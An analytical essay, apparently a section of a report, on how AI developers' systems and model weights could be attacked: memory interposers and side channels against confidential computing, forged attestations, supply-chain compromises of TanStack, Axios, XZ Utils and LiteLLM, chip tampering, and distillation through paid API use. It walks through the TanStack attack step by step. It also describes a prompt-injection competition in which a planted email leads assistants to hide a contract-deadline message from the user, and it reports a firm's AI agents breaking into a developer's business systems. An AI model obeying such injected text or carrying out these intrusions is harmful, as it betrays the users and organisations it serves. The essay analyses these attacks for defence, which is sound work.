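Customers' questions are also small enough to steal. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) recovered them from virtual machines protected by TDX, Intel's technology for hiding a customer's data from the cloud company. Before a language model can process text, a program on the CPU looks up each piece of the text in a table. The researchers could work out the words by observing which parts of memory this program accessed. They needed control of the host software but no physical access, and the attack worked on all three generations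 of Intel server processors they tested.

A proof that the server computes the right answer, such as the one the Keystone project is working towards, would not prevent this attack. But software can close this channel. Hornetz and colleagues built a lookup table that accesses memory in the same pattern whatever the text is, and the slowdown was acceptable. Engineers could require this fixed pattern in the specification and prove that the software follows it. In *TDXRay*, a response to the study, AMD classes such channels as already known and outside what its own product protects against, and advises developers to write their software accordingly.

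A processor's power use also depends on the data it handles. AMD describes an attack in which researchers recovered parts of an encryption key by reading the processor's power measurements through software. Someone close to the machine can also measure its electromagnetic emissions. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which the policy institute IAPS consulted 21 specialists, concludes that AI chips are probably poorly defended against such attacks. Independent researchers have difficulty checking this because the chip designs are secret.

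### A circuit board in the memory slot

Confidential computing runs code in a hardware-protected area meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator. Intel sells two versions for servers, SGX for single programs and TDX for whole virtual machines. AMD's version for virtual machines is SEV-SNP. All three encrypt data in main memory. In 2025, researchers broke all three with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

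| Attack | Type of memory | Equipment cost | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

Battering RAM's interposer manipulates the signals between processor and memory to reach data that should be inaccessible, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers helped develop the attack. WireTap's interposer only reads these signals, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. TEE.fail extends WireTap's method to DDR5, the newer memory in current servers.

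Listening works because of how these processors encrypt memory. If *K* is the key, *a* the address and *x* the data, the processor stores

*c* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *x*)

The formula stays the same from one write to the next, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value. An eavesdropper can learn which encrypted values stand for which data. Intel's earlier version for personal computers avoided this problem but could protect only 512 MB. The server version can protect up to a terabyte, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to that change.

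The researchers built their interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. An intelligence agency could easily have paid that, but the lower cost brings the attack within reach of hobbyists.

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires control of the operating-system kernel. A verified kernel could therefore hinder a technician working alone, provided the machine can't start any other kernel. In that case, software proofs would slightly improve physical security too. A verified kernel would not stop attackers who own the server and choose its software.

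Intel and AMD do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. It lists third-generation Xeon server processors as affected by the two DDR4 attacks, and the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6 as affected by TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix, as does its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, about a report from the KU Leuven team and others. AMD does sometimes fix physical attacks that it considers out of scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 against one such attack.

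The chip makers have a point, since chips can't control who enters the building where they run. But *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, notes that one company usually runs both the cloud software and the building. A customer who distrusts that company's software therefore still has to trust the company not to tamper with the running hardware.

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change the memory encryption through an update, so a repair will probably have to wait for new processors. Most AI accelerators have their memory in the same package as the processor, which leaves no slot for an interposer. An attacker can still get around this by forging the evidence that the machine is protected.

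### What attestation proves

An attestation is a signed statement from hardware about what code it is running, or from a build system about what code it has built. When a protected virtual machine starts, the processor computes a short fingerprint of the machine's code and signs it with a secret key. A certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

Before sending a remote server the key that decrypts the model's weights, an AI developer can check the signature and firmware version in the server's attestation report and compare the reported fingerprint with that of the verified program. If these checks pass, the server should be running the program that the developer proved correct. Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is correct. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points out that it also does not show where the machine is or who runs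 it.

If the signing key leaks, an attacker can produce a valid statement that a server is running the verified program while it runs something else. The developer would then send the decryption key to the attacker. Chuang and colleagues extracted such a key from a fully updated Intel machine. They then ran an unprotected language model application and passed NVIDIA's attestation check with a statement from a GPU in another computer.

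The attacker can buy a server of the same type, extract its key at home and use the key to impersonate a protected machine, all without entering the developer's data centre. Guards there don't help if the developer will send secrets to any genuine chip.

The remedy is to accept only known chips. In Sakurai's scheme, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique number of each processor it owns, and anyone who checks an attestation also checks that certificate. This adds about 5 milliseconds. An attacker can't get around the check with a stolen key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors. Both schemes assume that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines, so they stop someone with a server at home but not a bribed technician.

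Some signing keys can leak without any physical access. AMD designed SEV-SNP so that a break-in through old firmware would not compromise newer versions. In simplified form, each firmware version *v* has its own secret *k*ᵥ, and the chip calculates the secret for the version before it with a one-way function *H*:

*k*ᵥ₋₁ = *H*(*k*ᵥ)

Someone with an old secret can't reverse *H* to find a newer one, but the root secret, where the chain starts, is enough to calculate them all. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the root secret from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They needed full control of the host and its firmware, which a cloud company's administrator may have.

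AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack relies on an earlier flaw that was already public. AMD's reply does not address the main problem Shen and Qin found, which is that an attacker can reinstall the old, flawed firmware, extract the secret and then forge a statement that the newest firmware is running. A developer who relies on attestation would be safer rejecting this generation of chips at all firmware versions.

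### Who can use these attacks?

| Route | What the attacker needs | Who may have it |
|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer | Permission to run programs on a vulnerable machine | Cloud customers, researchers, intruders |
| Timing and memory access | A program on the same processor, or control of the host | The same people, and administrators |
| Interposer in the developer's server | A few minutes with the open machine, usually with control of its software | Technicians and administrators working together; states |
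| Interposer in the attacker's own server | A suitable server and some skill | Criminal groups, states, hobbyists |
| Power and emissions | Sensitive equipment near the chip or its power supply | Mostly states; technicians |

If software bugs become rare, Rowhammer and timing attacks are the hardware attacks most likely to attract hackers. They serve the same goal as software exploits, require related skills and carry little risk of arrest. Hackers would probably switch to them most where many customers share machines. A developer can prevent much of this switch by never letting outsiders run programs on hardware that holds the model weights.

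Using an interposer in the developer's own building is much harder and riskier for a criminal. The device costs little compared with the value of a leading model, but someone has to carry it in, install it and risk prison. The attacker also gets only the data on that machine, and the TEE.fail equipment monitors only one of the 16 or more memory channels on an Intel server.

States can get physical access more easily. KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as ways to reach a motherboard. A government may also have legal power over a data centre in its territory, which would remove the risk of arrest for its agents. IAPS expects energy shortages and permit delays to push many AI data centres outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable.

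All these attacks are research demonstrations, so they show what is possible but not how often such attacks happen. An agency that can recruit a technician might find it easier to recruit someone who already has access to the weights.

### How far proofs reach into a chip

Chip designers describe their circuits in a language that specifies what happens in every clock cycle. From such a description, engineers could prove properties of the design that the seL4 developers must now assume about the hardware. For instance, they could prove that an instruction for clearing the caches clears all of them and always takes the same time.

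Proofs for a whole accelerator are a long way off. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), Hasan, Hasan and colleagues used AI agents to examine a single module of an open NVIDIA accelerator design, the one that receives configuration requests. The module doesn't check who sends a request. In simulation it accepted all 31 test requests, and 30 of them reached other parts of the chip, but this result was not formally proved. Hasan and colleagues stress that the missing check is a vulnerability only if untrusted programs can reach the module, which depends on the rest of the chip.

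Physics sets a firmer limit, because the design describes zeros and ones but not leaking charge or radio waves. A defence against Rowhammer depends on two statements:

- The chip refreshes a row before its neighbours have received *N* accesses.
- Fewer than *N* accesses never flip a bit.

Engineers can prove the first from the design of the circuit that counts accesses. The second depends on the material, so manufacturers can only measure it on samples and add a safety margin. Chips vary, and researchers keep finding access patterns that do more damage.

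Lin and colleagues recommend counting accesses in this way, along with stronger error correction. Current error correction already takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10%. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, though the GPU's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

An owner can reduce emissions by putting the machines in a metal enclosure and filtering their power supply. Shielding of 60 decibels cuts the power of a signal to a millionth. An attacker can compensate by recording the same computation many times and averaging, but needs about a million times as many recordings, so a measurement that took one second would take more than 11 days. If the server changes its keys every hour, each key is replaced before the attacker can finish. This is good protection, but it depends on measurements of the shielding and a guess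 about the attacker's equipment.

An enclosure can also show that someone has opened it, or erase the keys when they do. That would protect against interposers, which are hard to find once installed. The one used in Battering RAM can stay inactive to avoid detection, according to SecurityWeek. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposed extending attestation to the whole building, with tamper-evident cameras and access records that outsiders could check. Aarne said that much of the technology exists but lacks common standards. Sealed machines are inconvenient to maintain, because large data centres constantly replace failed parts, and every repair gives someone a reason to open the case.

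Limits on outbound data slow both insiders and intruders who have stolen a key. IAPS warns that data can also leave through the separate network for managing the machines, so the limits have to cover that network too. They don't stop a technician from carrying data out on a storage drive, since a two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. To guard against this, a developer needs encrypted drives and searches at the door.

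## Suppliers of software and hardware

An AI developer writes only a small part of the software it runs and makes almost none of its own hardware, so an attacker can tamper with a product before the developer receives it. Searches at the door that stop people from carrying data out of a building do little to keep tampered products from coming in.

Several parties handle software before it reaches the recipient. Programmers write source code and combine it with packages, which are ready-made components that other people publish. A build server turns the result into a finished program, and the publisher signs the program with a secret key so that recipients can tell where it came from. A valid proof about one of these steps may not cover the next.

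| Step | What an attacker could change | What happens to a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The program or its specification | Anyone can recheck it against the code |
| Packages | One of hundreds of components | It often assumes that the packages behave |
| Build server | The finished program | A proof about the source no longer applies, but a proof about the finished bytes exposes the change if it breaks the property |
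| Signing key | Who seems to have approved the program | A thief can sign anything, but can't honestly prove a false theorem |
| Chip delivery | The circuits | A proof about the design doesn't carry over to the object |
| Outside services | Software on another company's computers | The customer never receives the code and has nothing to check |

### Malware in genuine TanStack releases

TanStack is a collection of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. Developers download them from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages to npm within six minutes. TanStack's *Postmortem*, which founder Tanner Linsley wrote the same day, explains how the attacker did it.

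TanStack uses GitHub Actions, a service that automatically tests and publishes code. Anyone may propose a change to the project, and one automatic test measured how each proposal would affect the size of the packages. To do so, it ran the proposed code without waiting for a maintainer's approval. The attack took four steps:

1. The attacker proposed a change with a harmless title. When the size test ran it, hidden code saved altered files in a cache, which the project uses to avoid downloading the same packages again.
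2. The attacker replaced the proposal with an empty one and closed it. The altered files stayed in the cache.
3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted someone else's legitimate fix. This started the release process, which loaded the altered files and ran the malware in them.
4. The malware searched the build server's memory for a temporary token that allows the release process to publish packages, and used it to upload infected versions directly to npm.

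On any computer that installed one of these versions, the malware looked for passwords and keys to cloud services. It then tried to infect other packages the victim maintained.

The person who set up the size test had tried to make it safe by giving it read-only permission. But saving to the cache didn't depend on that permission, and the release process used the same cache. Linsley notes that the cache worked as designed, so a proof that GitHub's cache meets its specification would not have prevented the attack.

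An outside researcher raised the alarm about 20 minutes after the uploads. Linsley attributes the quick detection partly to luck, because the malware happened to break the project's tests, which made it easier to notice. In *Jack Herrington on TanStack’s npm Mini Shai-Hulud Compromise*, Holterhoff interviewed one of the maintainers, who thought the attacker had spent a long time studying the project's public build system, probably with help from AI. Herrington said the packages stayed available for three to four hours. npm does not let publishers withdraw packages that others depend on, so TanStack had to wait for npm's staff to remove them.

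The malware infected two employees' devices at OpenAI, an AI developer, and stole a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories, according to the company's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so the company replaced the certificates. It found no sign that anyone had altered its software or taken customer data. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* describes how the same packages led to a ransom incident at that company, though investigators found no tampering with the code it delivers to users.

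### What a provenance statement attests

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance statements. A provenance statement is an attestation from a build system. In simplified form, its content is

the package with fingerprint *h* came from workflow *w*, running in repository *r* on branch *b*

Security Horror's *Signed, Attested, Malicious* (2026) points out that the infected packages had accurate attestations, because the genuine release workflow had run in the genuine repository, on the right branch. The attestations didn't cover whether the workflow had loaded the files the maintainers reviewed, or what the finished code does.

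A more detailed statement would have helped a little. The malware uploaded the packages itself, while the workflow's publishing step never ran because the tests had failed. Linsley therefore suggests checking which step of a workflow an upload comes from. An attacker could get around this check by altering the files earlier and letting the normal step publish them.

Provenance is still worth checking, because it forces an attacker to take over the build process instead of just stealing a password. AutoDoc Security Notes contrasts TanStack with Axios, a library for sending web requests. The malicious Axios versions of March 2026 had no provenance because the attacker had uploaded them by hand with stolen credentials, so a recipient who required provenance would have rejected them.

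### Two weeks for Axios, two years for XZ Utils

The Axios attackers began by deceiving the project's lead maintainer. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the maintainer's account of a fake company, a convincing chat workspace and a video meeting, during which the maintainer installed a supposedly missing component that gave the attackers control of the computer. This took about two weeks. Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group, according to *OpenAI Revokes macOS App Certificate* (The Hacker News, 2026). When users reported the malicious versions, the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete the reports. The first malicious version was available for just under three hours.

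The malicious version of Axios was available long enough for an OpenAI workflow that signs its Mac apps, including ChatGPT, to download and run it. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the signing certificate probably didn't leak, given the order of events, but the company replaced it anyway. An attacker with the certificate could have signed malware as genuine OpenAI software. OpenAI traced the incident to a configuration mistake in the workflow, which accepted a tool by a label whose contents could change, instead of one exact version, and set no minimum age for new packages.

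XZ Utils took much longer to compromise. One volunteer had for years maintained this compression library, which most Linux systems include. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful fixes. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed the volunteer to accept help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and, in February 2024, released a version with a backdoor. The backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands on certain Linux machines through their remote login program.

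The backdoor had been in public releases for about five weeks when Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in late March after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but few systems in everyday use. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, though many security researchers think the patience of the attack suggests that a state was behind it.

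A waiting period works well against quick attacks. A rule against installing package versions less than three days old would have blocked the malicious versions of Axios and TanStack, but not those of XZ Utils. The rule also delays urgent security fixes, unless someone approves exceptions. OpenAI had begun introducing such a rule after the Axios incident, but the two devices that the TanStack malware infected hadn't received it yet.

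AI may make the slower kind of attack easier. An attacker used to need a skilled programmer to make useful contributions to a project for two years, but AI agents could now do this for hundreds of projects at once and wait for an overworked maintainer to offer one of them more control.

### Sending the proof with the program

In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code, in which the supplier delivers a program together with a proof that it is safe. The recipient first chooses a policy *P*, for instance that the program reads only its own memory. When a program *b* arrives with a proof *π*, the recipient's computer does the following:

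1. It works out from the delivered bytes exactly which statement must be true for *b* to obey *P*.
2. It checks that *π* proves this statement.
3. It runs *b* only if the check succeeds.

The supplier has to find the proof, which may be hard. Checking it is usually much easier, and took a few milliseconds in Necula and Lee's early tests with small network filters.

If someone alters the program in transit, the first step normally produces a different statement, and the old proof fails. If the old proof still works, the altered program also obeys the policy. The recipient therefore has to trust the policy, the checking software and the machine, but not the programmer, the compiler, the build server or the signing key.

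Some of the recent AI-written proofs come close to this. The theorem about xv6, MIT's small teaching kernel, covers the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so a recipient can check that the delivered bytes match. Claude's proofs for 123 libraries also cover compiled programs, but not the x86 versions developers usually download.

The size of the proofs is another difficulty, because few recipients will want to recheck 180 million lines whenever they install something. A trusted organisation could check the proofs once and sign the result, but recipients would then depend again on a signature and on whoever holds the key.

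### Would a proof have stopped the TanStack attack?

The protection a proof gives depends on what the recipient's policy requires. If npm users had demanded a proof that each package never crashes, malware that steals passwords without crashing would have satisfied the policy. A proof that the library's functions return the right results would not have helped either, because those functions could still work correctly while a separate script stole the passwords during installation.

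A stricter policy would have blocked the infected packages. It might require that installing a package runs none of its code, and that the package never reads files outside its own folder. The infected packages broke both rules, so no valid proof of compliance could exist. The attackers would have needed the proof checker to accept a false proof. This is possible, since Lean accepted false proofs in 2026, but it is much harder than what the attackers did.

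The policy must come from the recipient. If it came with the package, an attacker who controlled the package could weaken it. But recipients would have to write sensible policies for hundreds of packages, and some policies are harder to write than they look. Axios, for example, sends web requests, so a ban on network access would make it useless. The policy would have to allow requests only to the address that the calling program supplies. Otherwise a malicious version could send a copy of every request to the attacker.

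Simpler measures would have stopped this attack too. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) recommends turning off installation scripts by default, fixing the exact version and fingerprint of every package, keeping secrets away from build servers, and watching for newly published versions that behave oddly. None of these measures requires a proof, although Runtime Verification sells formal verification. A proof could, however, protect against malware inside the library's own functions, which turning off scripts doesn't do.

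### Building the same program twice

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code and tools gets exactly the same bytes. Several organisations can then build a program separately and compare hashes of the results. If one build server adds malware, its result will differ from the others.

Making builds reproducible takes some work, because many build tools insert the current time or process files in an unpredictable order. Debian, a large Linux distribution, has made most of its packages reproducible. The organisations only compare build results, so they don't need a specification of what the program should do. This is a big advantage over proofs for ordinary packages, whose authors may never write a specification.

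Reproducible builds don't help if the source code is malicious or if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that secretly inserts a backdoor into the login program and into any new version of the compiler. Everyone who used it would get identical bytes containing the backdoor. A proof about the finished bytes could reveal such a backdoor if the specification rules it out.

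Jia Tan put the script that activated the XZ Utils backdoor only in the archive that Linux distributions downloaded, not in the public repository. Anyone who recreated the archive from the repository could have noticed the extra script, but comparing programs built from the archive would not have exposed the backdoor, because they would all have contained it.

| Attack | Did provenance reveal it? | Could a separate build have revealed it? | Could a proof checked by the recipient have stopped it? |
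|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Probably no help, since an authorised maintainer made the release | Yes, if it started from the public repository | Yes, if the policy covered the whole login program and its libraries |
| Axios, March 2026 | Yes, it was missing | Yes | Yes, if the policy covered installation |
| TanStack, May 2026 | No, it was valid | Yes, if the other server did not use the altered cache | Yes, if the policy covered installation |

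The answers in the last two columns are judgements, because the defences were not in place. Both defences have to act before installation, so a comparison that takes a day does not protect a computer that installs a new version within minutes.

### Companies with access to an AI developer

AI developers also share data and accounts with outside companies. Mercor, for example, recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The company confirmed a breach that began with LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models (Nolan, 2026).

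TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* traces the attack on LiteLLM on 24 March 2026 back to an attack on 19 March on Trivy, a tool companies use to find security problems. The attackers used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for only about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Even so, the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) puts the number of affected organisations at over 2,500.

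Meta paused its work with Mercor, and OpenAI investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* links the breach to another incident, in which outsiders used information from Mercor to reach a restricted Anthropic model. Proofs about Anthropic's own servers would not have protected Mercor's data. Other suppliers create different risks. The Record reports that a testing company left machines running Claude open to the internet after a misunderstanding.

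In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems while taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Washington Post, Cathedral said its AI agents found a way in within 12 hours through flaws in commercial software that Anthropic uses for administration and sales. The agents reached meeting notes, salary details and internal chats about advanced models. Cathedral called this a warning to American companies, because flaws in ordinary business software had been enough to endanger one of the most advanced of them.

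Anthropic confirmed the access but said it was limited and that Cathedral had reached no model weights, source code or conversations with customers. The company had detected some of the activity through its monitoring before Cathedral reported it, and cut off access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the newspaper. He thought the problem was serious and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though many companies struggle with this.

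According to Anthropic, Cathedral spent several days trying and failing to break into the company's own software before turning to the suppliers' software. If so, this is a rare direct observation of tactical displacement, with the same attacker before and after the switch. However, Anthropic has an interest in telling the story this way, and several days of failure are hard to reconcile with a time of under 12 hours, unless Cathedral counted only the successful attempt.

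The switch was quick, perhaps because AI agents can search a sales tool for flaws as easily as they can search a server. But it led to less valuable data. A thief who wanted the weights would still have had to get from the business systems to the machines that store them. In the formula for residual risk, this case has a high *d* and a low *r*, at least for theft of weights. The internal chats might have been more useful to someone looking for know-how.

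### Tampering with chips before delivery

A chip's designer could add a backdoor or buy a ready-made circuit block that contains one. The factory could change the circuits during production. Someone could also intercept the finished server in transit and add a component.

The evidence is strongest for compromise during design and shipping. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. The company sold weakened machines to more than 100 governments over several decades, as the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported in 2020 from internal intelligence histories. A US document from 2010, leaked by Edward Snowden, describes how the National Security Agency intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed its own devices and sent the packages on to customers.

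In a more violent example from September 2024, pagers that Israel had secretly packed with explosives blew up in the hands of Hezbollah members across Lebanon. The operation was meant to kill rather than steal data, but it showed that a state can control the supply of an entire product without the buyer finding out.

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which a chip factory added a malicious circuit, but researchers have shown that it is possible. In 2016 a team at the University of Michigan built a processor with a hidden circuit that stores a little charge each time a program performs an unusual sequence of operations. After enough repetitions, the circuit gives that program full control of the machine. Normal tests would almost certainly never repeat the sequence often enough to trigger the circuit.

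Other reports remain disputed. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it, and American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt the denials. Nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence.

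Such disputes are hard to settle because chips are difficult to inspect. In 2023 a German team led by Endres Puschner compared electron-microscope images of four chips with their design files, after introducing 40 differences. Their software found 37 and missed three, all on the most modern of the four chips, whose features were still much larger than those of current AI chips. The method requires the design file, which a manufacturer usually keeps secret. It also destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only a sample and has to hope the rest are the same.

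If a fraction *f* of the chips has a backdoor and the buyer inspects *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one bad chip is at most

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If the backdoor is in the design, every chip has it (*f* is 1), and inspecting a single chip may be enough. If someone has tampered with 100 chips out of 100,000, a buyer has to inspect about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding a tampered one. Inspection destroys the chips, so at $30,000 each this would cost about $90 million. Sampling is practically useless when an agency intercepts a single server on its way to one customer.

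Attestation doesn't solve this problem either. A chip altered at the factory could still receive a genuine signing key from the manufacturer and would then produce valid attestations, much as TanStack's build system produced valid provenance for malware.

Buyers can still make tampering harder. They can buy from several distributors without announcing the destination, use tamper-evident packaging, and weigh or X-ray server boards to look for extra components. These precautions work best against interception and do nothing about a backdoor inside a chip. A developer of leading AI models also can't easily switch chip manufacturers, because TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips.

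### How much of the supplier route is made of code?

Proving suppliers' programs correct would have closed few of these routes. The attackers got in through deception at Axios, stolen credentials at LiteLLM, a badly configured workflow at TanStack and years of patient work at XZ Utils. Only the Cathedral intrusion seems to have depended on ordinary software flaws. These few well-known cases are not a representative sample, but they suggest that *s*, the share of harm that proofs remove at the source, is small for attacks through suppliers.

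Having the recipient check a proof of each package could help much more, because the check stops a harmful program no matter how it got into the package. If AI developers agreed on strict policies for the packages they all use, attackers would gain much less from taking over a maintainer's account. The people who would have to write those policies already struggle to keep installation rules up to date on every laptop.

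The reduction is probably small for hardware and outside services. A criminal group that can no longer poison a package is unlikely to start intercepting servers, which requires people on the ground and access to shipments. It would more likely use stolen passwords or deception to get into the systems of a contractor that holds the developer's data. A state could switch to tampering with hardware, and one with influence over a chip factory or a shipping route might have good reason to, since software proofs would not reveal the tampering.

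## Attacks through permitted use of the model

An attacker doesn't need to tamper with a chip or a package if the finished system will do what they want when asked. Such an attack can succeed even if every program meets its specification, because the system was built to allow the harmful act.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Norm Hardy described an early case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company that rented out computer time kept its billing records and a compiler in the same system directory. The compiler had permission to write files there so that it could record statistics about its own use. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

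The operating system correctly checked the compiler's permission, and the compiler wrote to the file the customer had named. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy because someone who lacks its authority induces it to use that authority for them. The compiler had permissions from the company and instructions from the customer, and it couldn't indicate to the operating system whether a particular write was for the company or the customer.

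Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and carries the permission to use it. The customer would have had to supply a token for the output file, and would have had none for the billing file. seL4 controls access with capabilities. But the programmer of a compiler can work out in advance whose request each write serves, which is much harder to do for an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as email, a web browser or a code editor.

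### Instructions in someone else's email

An agent receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into a document, and the agent carries them out with the user's permissions. For an AI developer, its own coding agents probably matter most. An agent with an engineer's permissions can do much of the damage that a deceived engineer could.

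*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition to attack agents in this way. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of one marketing email and uses it to try to make the assistant mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant is allowed to mark emails as read, since that is part of sorting an inbox.

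The competition had 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. About 3% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even a 0.5% success rate is high if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of at least one success after 139 attempts on the most resistant model and after 8 on the least resistant. Participants also succeeded at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, so they don't seem to have run out of ideas.

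Attacks are usually harder in practice than in the competition, where participants could see the conversation so far, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and could watch the agent's response before trying again. But they had only one turn and couldn't adapt their attack as a conversation went on. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better, but more capable models in the competition were only slightly more resistant, if at all. Staff of several companies whose models were tested helped write the study. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which should have limited any bias in their choice of targets.

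### Why "follows only the user's intent" is hard to specify

The obvious specification, that the agent performs an action only if the user intends it, would be hard to apply because the machine has only the user's words, which leave most of the details open.

Engineers could instead forbid an agent to follow instructions from outside text, but that would rule out much of what people use agents for. Someone who asks an agent to fix the problem in a bug report wants it to follow the report, within limits they never stated. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that resemble the user's task, such as adding a backdoor while fixing a bug. Both edits change the same code, so a list of forbidden actions can't separate them.

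A good definition wouldn't be enough either, because the agent's choices come from a model with billions of weights, and nobody knows how to prove that such a model satisfies the definition for every possible input. Even a server verified as Keystone plans would correctly compute the model's response to the attacker's instructions, because those instructions are part of the model's input.

Sometimes the user is the attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that built more than 20 dating apps with Claude and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and neither the money-making nor the deception was visible within a single conversation.

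In another case, a researcher used Claude to compile a collection of venom toxins for developing painkillers, which could also help someone design paralysing agents. Anthropic concludes that nobody can reliably tell a user's intent from such technical work, so a filter can't block all the harm and still allow all the benefit. The company wants to offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

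### Copying a model by buying its answers

Distillation trains one model on the answers of another so that it learns to imitate them. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as a common and inexpensive way to pass abilities from a large model to a smaller one. Developers do this with their own models all the time. A rival can do it too, by buying answers through the ordinary interface. The rival sends questions *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on to a model with weights *W*, and adjusts the weights *V* of its own model *g* until

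*g*(*V*, *x*ᵢ) ≈ *f*(*W*, *x*ᵢ) for every question *x*ᵢ

Anthropic forbids this in its terms and doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get round these rules (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In September, it described further campaigns by seven companies. The table gives the number of exchanges (a question and its answer) that Anthropic attributes to them.

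| Company | February 2026 account | September 2026 account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not mentioned | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not mentioned | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not mentioned | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
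| SenseTime | Not mentioned | No count; bought records of other people's exchanges |

The campaigns involved fraud, including false identities and stolen payment cards, but Anthropic's account doesn't mention a break-in to its servers. The requests carried valid credentials, and a single question may look harmless. According to the February account, the attack becomes visible only when variations of one question arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

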